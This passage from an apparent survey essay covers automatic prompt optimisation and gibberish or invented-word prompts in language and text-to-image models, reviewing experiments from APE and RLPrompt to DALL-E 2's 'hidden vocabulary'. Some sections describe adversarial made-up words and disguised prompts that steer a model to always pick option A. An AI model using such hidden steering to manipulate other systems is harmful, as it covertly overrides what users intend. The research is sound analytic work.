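APE, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no criticism step. A model proposes instructions, the program scores them, and the model rewords the high-scoring ones without being given their errors. In the ProTeGi paper's tests, APE came only 3.9% behind ProTeGi, so proposing and testing many prompts may account for much of the gain.

OPRO (2023) shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. GEPA (2025) brings back written criticism and combines it with evolutionary search, which keeps a varied population of prompts. GEPA can keep a prompt with a mediocre average score if that prompt does best on some examples.

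### The proposer as a prior

In all these methods, the proposing model can only offer text that it finds plausible. If *Q*(*p*) is the highest probability of the model writing a prompt *p* in any one proposal, then

$$P(p \text{ appears in } N \text{ proposals}) \le N \cdot Q(p).$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a ten-token string that is as unlikely under the model as random tokens has a probability of about 10<sup>−45</sup>, so even a million proposals would almost certainly not include it. A sensible ten-token edit might have a perplexity of 3 given the task and the criticism, or a probability of about one in 59,000. Many other edits would work equally well.

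The proposer therefore acts as a prior, like the fluency term in Nando Tezoh and colleagues' account of prompt inversion. But while a high enough task score can outweigh a fluency term, it can't help a prompt that the proposer never writes. The prior also depends on the task, so it favours text that looks like a reasonable instruction for that task over text that is merely fluent. This rules out most gibberish, but also readable prompts that work well but that the proposer is unlikely to write.

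### How the two approaches compare

| | Gradient-guided token search | Prompts written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the model's weights | text in, text out |
| Usual objective | probability of a target text | score on a task |
| Main cost | passes through a model one can run | calls to a model, often a paid one |
| Transfer | depends on the pair of models | depends on the models and the task |
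| Audit | deletion and replacement tests | reading, plus the same tests |

The objectives differ for practical reasons. Almost every token swap changes the target's probability a little, so a token search can use that probability to detect small improvements. A task score changes only when an answer does, but any wording of a correct answer can count, and the score works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

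Both approaches can be expensive. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, spent about $42,500 on calls to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or roughly $30 per optimisation run. Readable prompts can also fail to transfer between tasks. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, report that prompts optimised for one benchmark often don't help on another.

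### Fluent and gibberish prompts from one method

ProTeGi's prompts differ from evil twins in method, objective and model as well as readability, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of readability. Deng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using their method, RLPrompt, to learn both fluent and gibberish prompts. RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. This program, called the policy, is a small frozen version of GPT-2 with one trainable part of about 3 million parameters. It writes a prompt token by token, a second model uses the prompt, and the reward depends on the result. The method needs no gradients from the second model.

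For classification, the reward on each training example is

$$R = \lambda\,\big(P(\text{correct label}) - \max P(\text{other label})\big),$$

where λ is 200 if the answer is right and 180 if it is wrong. Suppose half the reviews are positive. A prompt that gives "great" a probability of 0.99 for every review earns 196 on the positive ones and −176 on the negative ones, an average of about 10. A prompt that gives the correct label 0.6 every time earns 40.

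The comparison of fluent and gibberish prompts used a different task, in which GPT-2 XL rewrote restaurant and business reviews to reverse their sentiment. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for preserving the content and one for having the right sentiment. To get fluent prompts, Deng and colleagues let the policy choose each token only from the 20 to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability. This lowered the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82. In the table, the joint score is the product of the three quality scores for each sentence, averaged over all sentences. Each row for learned prompts is an average over three prompts.

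| Prompt | Content | Sentiment | Fluent output | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 33.6 |
| Learned, fluent | 52.4 | 96.2 | 94.6 | 46.7 |
| Learned, gibberish | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 |
| Hand-written, average of three | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 53.4 |
| Hand-written, best | 72.1 | 94.8 | 91.6 | 62.3 |

Gibberish prompts scored almost 15 points higher than the learned fluent prompts, but the best hand-written prompt did as well as gibberish. The fluent prompts did badly because they didn't get the model to preserve the content. One of them, "I love my life (", sets a cheerful tone but doesn't indicate that the output should be a version of the input. The gibberish prompts contained words such as "contrasts", "Comparison" and "differed", which suggest two related texts. A hand-written prompt can be long enough to state this relation directly, while the learned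 prompts had only five tokens. The 15-point gap therefore measures how much scores fall when five-token prompts must be fluent under a strict filter. Requiring only that prompts be readable would probably lower scores much less.

The best hand-written prompt introduces "some text" and then "a rewrite of the text, which is more positive", as a document containing both versions might. A direct instruction to rewrite the sentence with the same meaning scored only 47.4. GPT-2 has had no instruction tuning, so a prompt that resembles a document works better than a command.

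Deng and colleagues noticed that certain words recurred in the learned classification prompts, and tried some of them alone. Putting "Absolutely" between a film review and the gap for the verdict gave RoBERTa-large 91.7% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for "It was" and 92.5% for the five-token learned prompts. One ordinary word thus gave almost all of the gibberish's advantage over "It was". It also reads naturally, since "Absolutely terrible" is a normal way to end a review. But a language model asked to propose an instruction would be unlikely to suggest "Absolutely".

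### What effective readable prompts share

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* looks for properties that effective prompts have in common. One is that they correct a model's bias towards particular answers. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large each prompt with a neutral text, such as "This is a movie review", and measured the entropy of the labels:

$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log P(y).$$

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two labels. Prompts with higher entropy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 for film reviews, 0.75 for product reviews and 0.43 for news topics. A prompt consisting of "disappointing." and a quotation mark reached 84.4% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 66.5% for no prompt, possibly because the negative word offsets GPT-2's tendency to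 answer "positive" and so raises the entropy.

Effective prompts also related to the task's subject. The researchers had GPT-3 continue the ten best film-review prompts and ten random sentences, then counted words such as "movie" and "director". The average count was 23.4 for the prompts and 1.3 for the random sentences. This partly overlaps with the first property, because the counted words included the labels "positive" and "negative".

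To test both findings, the researchers searched for prompts that were balanced and on topic, without using any correct answers. These prompts beat an existing method of correcting label bias by 5.2 percentage points on average. (The paper's figure of 7.0% is the relative improvement.) This result is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers selected for these properties directly.

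None of the prompts stated the task. The prompt "Mascara" followed by a line break scored 82.2% on product reviews, including reviews of products other than make-up. A person can read the word but would not know what to do with it. Readable prompts can therefore work by shifting a model's default answers and setting a topic, which gibberish can also do.

In the same paper, encouraging fluency raised average accuracy on product reviews from 75.3% to 86.4%, whereas RLPrompt's filter lowered its scores. Encouraging fluency was a much weaker constraint than the filter, since the resulting prompts still had a typical perplexity of about 34,000. A weak preference for fluency may mainly keep a search from fitting chance patterns in the training examples, while a strict filter removes useful prompts.

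These results come from GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which date from 2019. The evil-twins experiment used a newer chat model but didn't measure success at a task. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests prompt-optimisation methods on three fairly small language models and four specialised tasks. The methods include RLPrompt, as well as OPRO and PromptWizard, which have a model edit the prompt. All three sometimes made performance considerably worse, and the paper's own method, which searches over sequences of edits, did better overall. The paper also cites an earlier result in which PromptWizard worked reliably with GPT-4 but made performance worse with a small Llama model. Small models may be poor at working out what is wrong with a prompt.

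### Right for the wrong reasons

ProTeGi's criticisms give a reason for each edit, so researchers can test whether the reasons matter by making them wrong. Melcer and colleagues ran this test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. They compared the model's answers with the correct ones in the feedback for some runs, and in others replaced the correct answers with wrong ones or left them out.

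If criticisms worked like gradients, wrong answers should have made the prompts worse. Accuracy did not drop significantly in any of twelve comparisons. Half of these comparisons used five runs per condition and had only a 12% chance of detecting a large effect. The other half used 30 runs and had a 79% chance. The comparisons may therefore have missed small harms, but wrong answers clearly didn't ruin the prompts. Leaving the answers out significantly lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles.

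Two other results count against the comparison with gradients. Accuracy on the 30 training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, whereas gradient descent would normally have kept improving it. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the prompts didn't lead the model to reproduce them.

Melcer and colleagues think the edits mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to avoid being cut off. This would explain why the particular errors hardly matter. It also fits their finding that asking Claude to improve the prompt, without any examples, raised scores on science and arithmetic. But optimisation with feedback raised arithmetic scores further, so the examples did help there.

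Selection can matter more than the edits themselves. In one set-up for the logic puzzles, writing five new prompts per round and keeping the one that scored best on a validation set clearly beat accepting each new prompt untested. Writing one prompt per round and rejecting it if it was worse brought no significant gain, so the benefit in this set-up seems to come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

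One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles resulted from a mistake by a second model, which in that run judged the answers without seeing the answer key. Claude had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. The judge model's verdict was that all three were telling the truth, although the puzzle left one of them undetermined. The next criticism included the false claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt repeated it and added an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy still rose, because "unknown" is seldom the correct answer and Claude gave it too often.

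Claude seems to have understood the instruction much as a person would. The prompt worked through its meaning, but the reason behind it was wrong, and it would probably fail on puzzles where "unknown" is often correct. Because the prompt is readable, someone checking it could notice the false claim, but they couldn't tell from reading alone that this claim mattered more than the rest of the eight-part prompt. Melcer and colleagues showed that it did by testing the prompt with each part removed and with each part alone, much as other researchers have pruned gibberish prompts.

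Gong and Wen studied many more edits. They compared 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from the optimiser DSPy, and checked for similar patterns in 17,708 pairs from GEPA and another optimiser, TextGrad. For each type of edit, they compared the change in accuracy after that edit with the change after other edits, weighting the pairs so that the two groups were similar in prompt length, number of examples and room for improvement. Four associations between types of edit and changes in accuracy remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

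| Edit | Task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant information | sequential reasoning | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | sequential reasoning | +6.2 points |
| Adding instructions such as "make sure to" | mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Adding demands such as "be concise" | logic | −8.3 points |

The mathematics result looks fragile. The models already averaged 97% on those benchmarks, so accuracy had little room to rise. Most of the effect came from one benchmark, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other. Gong and Wen don't claim that the edits caused these changes. Optimisers may add instructions when a prompt is already performing poorly, and they often change several things at once. Still, the results give little support to the idea that sensible-sounding advice helps everywhere.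 In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025) likewise found that improving a single property of a prompt often helped reasoning more than improving several together.

Neither the experiments with wrong answers nor the analysis of edits measures how often an edit helps for the reason its criticism gives. Researchers would have to check whether each edit fixes the kind of error its criticism describes more than it fixes other errors. They could also swap criticisms between prompts and see whether the edits become less useful. If they didn't, the criticisms would mainly be triggering more rewording.

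## Prompts whose meaning does not fit the task

A readable prompt can have an effect that its meaning doesn't explain. This would be a bigger problem than gibberish for people who write instructions, because they couldn't detect it by reading the prompt. Conversely, a prompt that is hard to read can still work through the meaning of its words, as a telegram does.

### Wrong instructions that work as well as right ones

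The sentence about single-family zoning came from an experiment in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, for which Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for joining the two sentences in the inference task. The model answered each resulting prompt with "yes" or "no".

| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Sensible | "Are we justified in saying that" |
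| Mildly misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Badly misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Empty | nothing |

They trained several models on between 4 and 256 labelled examples in each template, except GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt instead. Every model learned about as fast from the irrelevant templates as from the sensible ones. If the models used instructions as people do, they should have learned fastest from the sensible templates. Results for the misleading templates were mixed. ALBERT, a small masked model, did worse with the mildly misleading templates, while T0, an instruction-tuned model, did worse with the badly misleading ones. Almost every model did much worse with the empty templates, so the models weren't ignoring the added text.

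Labelled examples can teach a model the task whatever the template says, so a test without examples is more informative. In that test, the models without instruction tuning scored barely above chance. T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with sensible templates than with every other kind. It still scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the sensible questions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question correctly would have scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the template put a complaint about Middle English inflections between the sentences. These models date from 2019 to 2021, so the experiment can't show how current chat models would respond to these templates.

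The irrelevant templates may also contain hints about the task. The one about bonito flakes puts the second sentence in quotation marks and adds a question mark. A model could guess the task from a statement, a second statement turned into a question, and a choice between "yes" and "no". Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect in irrelevant templates but not in sensible ones, which fits this explanation.

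The models were far more sensitive to the meaning of the answer words than to the meaning of the instructions. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples by 22.2 percentage points. T0 learned much faster from an absurd question answered with "yes" and "no", such as whether the paragraph starts with "the", than from a sensible question answered with "cat" and "dog". People would probably handle arbitrary answer words better. Webson and Pavlick cite a study in which adults reached 60% accuracy on an arbitrary pairing after 18 trials, while the models had trouble reaching 60% on many such pairings even after 64 examples.

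### Deleting words from readable prompts

In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) made unreadable prompts by deleting words from readable ones. They illustrated the idea with MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

| Sentence added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
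| "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure …" | 81.5% |
| "Let's work out step by step to be sure we have the right answer" | 85.3% |
| "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" | 86.7% |

The 81.5% sentence, which ends "we have the right answer", came from the prompt optimiser APE. Deleting words from it raised accuracy by 5.2 points, but 3.8 of those came from a deletion that left a normal English sentence, and breaking the grammar added only 1.4. Even the ungrammatical version is easy to understand, so this case shows little more than that a model can do without some function words.

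PromptQuine, the search algorithm in the same paper, applies deletion to longer prompts made of solved examples, without adding or reordering words. It starts with copies of one prompt and deletes between one and four random tokens from each. It then scores the copies on a small set of labelled examples and makes further deletions to the better ones to produce the next generation. Only new copies can enter the population, which helps keep the search from settling too early on a mediocre prompt. At the end, PromptQuine ranks the best prompts again on 200 held-out examples.

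The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on six classification tasks. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder use a language model to write readable instructions, while RLPrompt produces gibberish.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solved examples, one per category | 69.6% |
| Solved examples, four per category | 72.0% |
| RLPrompt | 67.5% |
| EvoPrompt | 73.6% |
| Promptbreeder | 75.8% |
| PromptQuine, starting from one example per category | 77.5% |
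| PromptQuine, starting from four per category | 81.3% |

Almost half of PromptQuine's 1.7-point lead over Promptbreeder comes from one task, natural language inference. The lead is 6.1 points when both methods use four examples per category.

Two existing programs that compress prompts by removing the least informative words lowered average accuracy from 69.6% to 68.1% and 55.7%, so shorter prompts aren't better in general. Deletion seems to help only when a search tests which deletions work. Accuracy also depends on small details of the starting prompt. When Wang and colleagues changed its separators and minor wording, the accuracy of the pruned prompts on natural language inference ranged from 60.8% to 75.1%, a spread about twice the gain from pruning on that task.

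The pruned prompts look like nonsense, but many still contain the possible answers, such as "Yes" or "Unknown". Removing these words lowered accuracy slightly on average, and also removing the cues before them, such as "Sentiment:", lowered it much more. A pruned prompt can therefore still give the model the possible answers and the format, which is much of what solved examples normally provide.

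When Wang and colleagues replaced the answer words with random ones, the unpruned prompts scored close to chance. After pruning, some did nearly as well as prompts with meaningful answer words, particularly on a 70-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open. The examples still pair texts with their arbitrary labels, and pruning may make that pairing easier for the model to pick up.

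### Searching for irrelevant prompts

PromptQuine's prompts are unreadable but consist of words about the task. Batorski and colleagues instead looked for readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task. They had Qwen3.5-27B write system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before the user's message. For mathematics, a filter rejected any prompt containing words such as "number", "equation" or "calculate". Other subjects had similar lists of banned words.

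The search program tests 24 prompts on training questions, then has Qwen write 24 new variations on the best five. After three rounds of variations, there are 96 candidates in total. The program picks a winner using separate validation questions, then tests it on questions not used in the search. For school arithmetic, the winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B was about an archivist who feeds a scroll into a fire until one symbol survives. The model solved 92.0% of the problems with this prompt.

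The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. PromptWizard tailors its instructions to each benchmark. "Best general prompt" is the best of seven standard prompts, including the request to think step by step.

| Model | Think step by step | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
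| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

Irrelevant prompts came first only on the largest model, though they were close to the best method on the other three.

### Hints in the rituals

These prompts may be less irrelevant than they seem, given the instructions to the model that wrote them. For arithmetic, the instructions called for text that would "subtly induce a disciplined response style", and they required every prompt to include a direction to answer the user's question directly. The filter could remove words about mathematics but not advice given through a metaphor. For graduate-level science questions, the winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot, much like the options in a multiple-choice question.

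Batorski and colleagues checked whether the prompts were irrelevant by comparing their embeddings with those of the task descriptions. The irrelevant prompts were about as dissimilar from the tasks as random text. But embedding similarity mostly measures whether two texts share a topic, and an instruction to give one brief answer can suit a task on any topic.

They also searched for a single prompt per model that would work on all seven benchmarks. The best one for Qwen3.5-27B instructs the model to leave out introductions, explanations and context, and to return only the option label or the value. It contains no ritual, and it averaged 73.3%, as high as the prompts tailored to each benchmark. A developer could easily write such an instruction, so this prompt is relevant to the task and isn't an unnatural prompt.

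Gibberish prompts worked as well as the irrelevant stories. Batorski and colleagues asked for prompts made mostly of meaningless strings, with a little English to hold them together. On the science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these, 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best general prompt. However, the example in the paper also contains the short commands "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "Do not write more". These commands may have produced the higher scores, which would explain why the stories weren't needed.

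In another test, the goal was to make models choose option A whatever the question. The prompt-writing model was given this goal but had to avoid stating it openly. One of the resulting prompts describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a cloud, and adds that when options appear, "the first one is the only presence felt", a thinly disguised instruction to choose the first option. With prompts of this kind, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of the science questions, compared with 92.2% when told "Always pick the first answer" and 56.7% with gibberish prompts. The readable prompts evidently worked largely through their meaning.

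Steering towards kinds of number was less successful. One prompt, about "harmonic doubling" and a "matched pair", was meant to elicit even numbers on school arithmetic problems. With such prompts, Qwen3.5-27B gave even answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a direct command. The paper doesn't report how often the model gives even answers without steering, so the prompts may have had no effect. The results for primes make this more plausible. With prompts meant to elicit primes, all four models gave prime answers 14.4% to 15.4% of the time despite their very different abilities, which suggests that about 15% is the usual share.

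The winning prompts for a set of harder mathematics problems are better evidence for the paper's claim. The one for Qwen3.5-27B is about a scribe copying a forbidden text, and includes an instruction to describe the quill, the ink and the candle. It requires a final line for the answer but contains no obvious advice on solving problems. Prompts found this way averaged 46.0% on these problems, compared with 33.3% for PromptWizard.

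Batorski and colleagues also tested the prompts they found for OLMo-3-7B on other benchmarks and on the two smallest models. They report that the prompts transfer poorly, but the worst failures came from moving between benchmarks with different answer formats. OLMo solved 89.7% of the school arithmetic problems with prompts made for those problems and 14.2% with prompts made for medical questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 0.1% with the medical prompts. The published prompts for multiple-choice benchmarks require a letter as the final answer, which is always wrong for an arithmetic problem.

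Transfer between models on the same benchmark was much better. In five of six cases, the small models scored only one to five points lower with OLMo's prompts than with their own. In the sixth, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 15 points lower on school arithmetic. Much of what makes these prompts work is therefore not specific to one model.

### Answer length and selection

The experiments limited each response to 256 tokens. Asking a model to think step by step encourages a long response, and the model gets no credit if the limit cuts it off before the final answer. This could explain why Qwen3.5-27B scored only 33% on both the science questions and the harder mathematics when asked to think step by step. Guessing among four options would give about 25% on the science questions. Many of the winning prompts ask for few words or forbid explanation, which would help a model finish within the limit.

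Batorski and colleagues show that length doesn't explain why their prompts work, since PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times longer on average. But they don't report how long the responses were or how many hit the limit. They also didn't test a plain request for a short answer, which would be the most important comparison.

Choosing the best of 96 prompts can't inflate the test scores in the usual way, because the search and the final test used different questions. But it does make the comparison with the general prompts unfair, because nobody tuned those for each benchmark. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison, and it lost by only five points on Qwen3.5-27B.

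Some of the test sets are also small. Scores on the murder mysteries move in steps of two points, which implies 50 questions and a standard error of six or seven points. The science set seems to have 90 questions and the harder mathematics set 100, so the scribe's result is less certain than its 13-point lead suggests. But the school arithmetic and medical sets have more than 1,200 questions each, and there the irrelevant prompts beat PromptWizard by 8.9 and 5.8 points on Qwen3.5-27B, which is too much to be sampling error. Repeating the tests with a much higher token limit, and with "Give only the final answer" as an extra comparison, would show whether the rituals do anything beyond shortening the model's output.

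## Gibberish words in text-to-image models

Gibberish prompts also work on text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) copied the best-known examples from pictures generated by OpenAI's DALL-E 2, rather than finding them with a search algorithm. Some of these garbled words produced consistent pictures when used as prompts, and the paper concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

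### Copying words from pictures

DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling, so the writing in its pictures was usually nonsense. Daras and Dimakis got it to produce such writing with prompts like "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." They then used pieces of the subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. The same farmer prompt also yielded "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. The subtitles from a picture of two whales talking about food produced images of seafood.

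Other drawn words gave random pictures, and Daras and Dimakis write that finding robust ones took a lot of experimentation. They don't report how many strings they tried, which makes their successes harder to judge. Suppose that one gibberish string in twenty happens to give consistent pictures of something recognisable. Someone who tries 40 strings then has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>) of finding at least one. The consistency would hold up if the test were repeated, but it wouldn't show any connection between the string and the picture it came from.

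That connection is loose even in the most famous case, since the prompt was about vegetables and the string produced birds. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables, but a similar story could be invented for almost any result. In a Twitter thread, Bach (2022) accepted that the string produces birds but called its link to the drawn text spurious, because DALL-E 2 draws different garbled words every time.

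Janelle Shane tried the method informally in *Reading tea leaves*, a post on her blog AI Weirdness. The prompt "Te at Ecnge", taken from a picture of a message in tea leaves, produced images of cups of tea, tea plants and a stork. On another attempt, the tea-leaf messages produced energy drinks or plates of food. "Cnlomeno", the label on a snail in a list of common mammals, produced bowls of food and grand architecture. As a control, she entered "wltlttf", a paint colour name from an old neural network, and also got a crisp, identifiable set of images. Shane still guessed that the drawn text isn't entirely random, since some of it is a scrambled version of words in the original prompt.

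### What a stable meaning would require

If a gibberish word has a stable meaning for a model, it should produce the same kind of picture with different random seeds, which set the noise that the model starts from. It should also keep that meaning in different sentences and styles, and combine with other words. It need not work on other models, because a model could have a vocabulary of its own. If it did work on them, that would suggest that the models had all learned the association from similar training data.

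"Apoploe vesrreaitais" works well across seeds, while the bug phrase works about half the time. However, this test is easy to pass. Aaron Snoswell, writing in The Conversation, points out that DALL-E 2 can't report that a prompt is unintelligible, so it draws something for every string. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes default images, which generators produce when a prompt is unfamiliar. A string that triggers one would give consistent pictures without having a meaning of its own. The test should therefore also check that other gibberish gives different pictures. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would probably pass this check too, since Shane's strings mostly gave food.

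The evidence that the phrases keep their meaning across sentences and styles is weaker. Daras and Dimakis asked for the bird phrase in several styles and always got flying creatures, but some were insects. The researcher Benjamin Hilton challenged the claim soon after it appeared. Vice reported that when he added "3D render" to a phrase associated with bugs, he got sea creatures and rocks. His best guess was that the apparent meanings came from random chance, or possibly that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the two-part Latin name of a species.

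To test whether their gibberish phrases could be combined, Daras and Dimakis joined the ones for birds and bugs with the word "eating". Only some of the images showed birds eating bugs. These are weak evidence that the bug phrase contributed its meaning, because pictures of birds eating often include insects anyway. Replacing the bug phrase with random letters would have shown whether it mattered.

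Real words don't pass a strict version of this test either. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave DALL-E 2 seventeen prompts containing a word with two senses. In about 80% of the images, the model drew both senses, such as a baseball bat beside the flying animal. Properties also spread between objects. When the prompt asked for a fish and a gold ingot, the fish was golden in all twelve images, but this never happened when the prompt left out "gold". Gibberish words might therefore still function as words for DALL-E 2 even if they combine unreliably. A fair test would compare them with ordinary nouns in the same sentences.

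Daras and Dimakis respond to doubts about robustness in their paper. They concede that the bug phrase is unreliable and that robust phrases are hard to find, but argue that even a few such prompts are a problem for security and for understanding the model. They are probably right, but here they are defending a weaker claim, that DALL-E 2 can behave unpredictably on strange input, which could be true even if the gibberish words don't form a vocabulary.

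### Word pieces from Latin names

DALL-E 2 gets its information about the prompt from CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into vectors. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images so that each image and its caption get similar vectors. Daras and Dimakis conjecture that CLIP's vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is close to its vector for "bird", but they don't explain why it would be.

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offers a possible reason. CLIP's tokenizer, like other byte-pair tokenizers, splits an unfamiliar word into pieces that also occur in other words. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives "apo", "plo" and "e" as a possible split of "Apoploe". Two Latin names of bird families begin with these pieces: Apodidae (swifts) with "apo" and Ploceidae (weavers) with "plo". If captions in the training data paired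 these names with photographs of birds, CLIP could have learned to associate the pieces with birds.

Millière presents this as a partial explanation, and it warrants caution because it was easy to fit to the result afterwards. There are hundreds of bird families, and "apo" also begins "apology" and "apostle". A stronger test is to build a word from pieces first and then see what the model draws. Raphael Gontijo Lopes did this with the names of two groups of fish, Placodermi and Actinopterygii, in a test that ScienceAlert (2022) reproduces. He prompted DALL-E 2 with "placoactin knunfidg", and it consistently drew fish. This is only one example, and the second word has no obvious connection with either group, but he had chosen the target in advance.

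Millière built many more words in this way, using two methods. The first, macaronic prompting, joins parts of words from several languages that mean the same thing. One result, "uccoisegeljaros", made DALL-E 2 draw birds:

| Piece | Taken from | Language |
|---|---|---|
| ucc | uccelli | Italian |
| oise | oiseaux | French |
| gel | Vögel | German |
| jaros | pájaros | Spanish |

CLIP's tokenizer receives only the finished word, so it may not split it into the four pieces in the table. Exact matches don't seem necessary. Millière reports that "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" work just as well, although they cut the same bird words at places that don't follow the tokenizer's divisions. CLIP's text encoder can apparently use approximate resemblance to several words at once.

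Independent evidence suggests that a vector between known words can still produce a clear picture. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024), Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues averaged CLIP's representations of two randomly chosen nouns and gave the result to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. For 62% of the pairs they mixed equally, at least two of ten images contained both concepts. The mixture of "armour" and "spider" gave armoured spiders. A mixture of words that all mean "bird" should mostly give birds.

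Millière's second method, evocative prompting, uses invented words that look like a certain type of name. They don't need to contain any recognisable part of a real word. "Vacyloraxin" resembles the name of a medicine, and "Woldenbüchel" produced images of a German or Austrian village. Pairs of Latin-looking words produced images of living things, and English fragments could make these more specific. For example, "flyosus wingensis" produced images of flying insects.

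This second method may explain more about the original phrases than the bird families do. If the phrases resemble species names, DALL-E 2 should draw living things, even if they are the wrong ones. That fits the failures of the bug phrase, which mostly produced other animals, and the flying insects that DALL-E 2 sometimes drew instead of birds.

### Transfer to DALL-E mini

Millière also tried some of his words on DALL-E mini, a smaller model with a different architecture, training set and tokenizer.

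| Invented word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizards | houses |
| Beaussoncour | a historic French town | 17th-century French portraits |

Since "maripofarterling" worked on both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, the association can't depend on one model's tokenizer. But "farpapmaripterling" uses parts of the same butterfly words and failed on DALL-E mini, so small differences in how the parts are joined matter. Millière suggests that the houses might not be complete failures, because both the strings and the architecture look French. If so, DALL-E mini responded to the general look of the word, while DALL-E 2 responded to its parts. This explanation is plausible, but it makes it harder to count any result as a failure.

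He also suggests that larger models may be more susceptible, since some of the words worked only on DALL-E 2 and none seemed to work only on DALL-E mini. If he designed the words on DALL-E 2, though, he was unlikely to notice any that worked only on DALL-E mini. The paper shows sample images instead of success rates, so it can't establish how reliable either method is.

### Prompts optimised to match an image

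Gradient-guided search can find image prompts directly, without anyone having to guess which word pieces might work. Wen and colleagues used PEZ, which rounds vectors to real tokens, to look for a prompt whose CLIP vector matched the vector of a target image. For a prompt *p* and an image *x*, they minimised

$$L(p) = 1 - \cos\big(f(p),\, g(x)\big),$$

where *f* and *g* are CLIP's text and image encoders. They then gave the prompt to Stable Diffusion, which used the same text encoder, and compared the new pictures with the target.

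The prompts mix gibberish with real words and sometimes emojis. The prompt for a picture of a campfire under the night sky includes "milkyway" and "campfire". Another, which captures a style of illustration, contains "stargazing illustration tutorials" and "watercolor" among fragments such as "sma" and "fiberlilycamila".

The table gives the average similarity between the target images and the new ones, measured by a larger CLIP model that the search hadn't used. The tool CLIP Interrogator writes a caption and adds phrases from a large bank of artists' names and popular prompt terms.

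| Prompt | Tokens | Web images | Everyday photos | Celebrity portraits | AI paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

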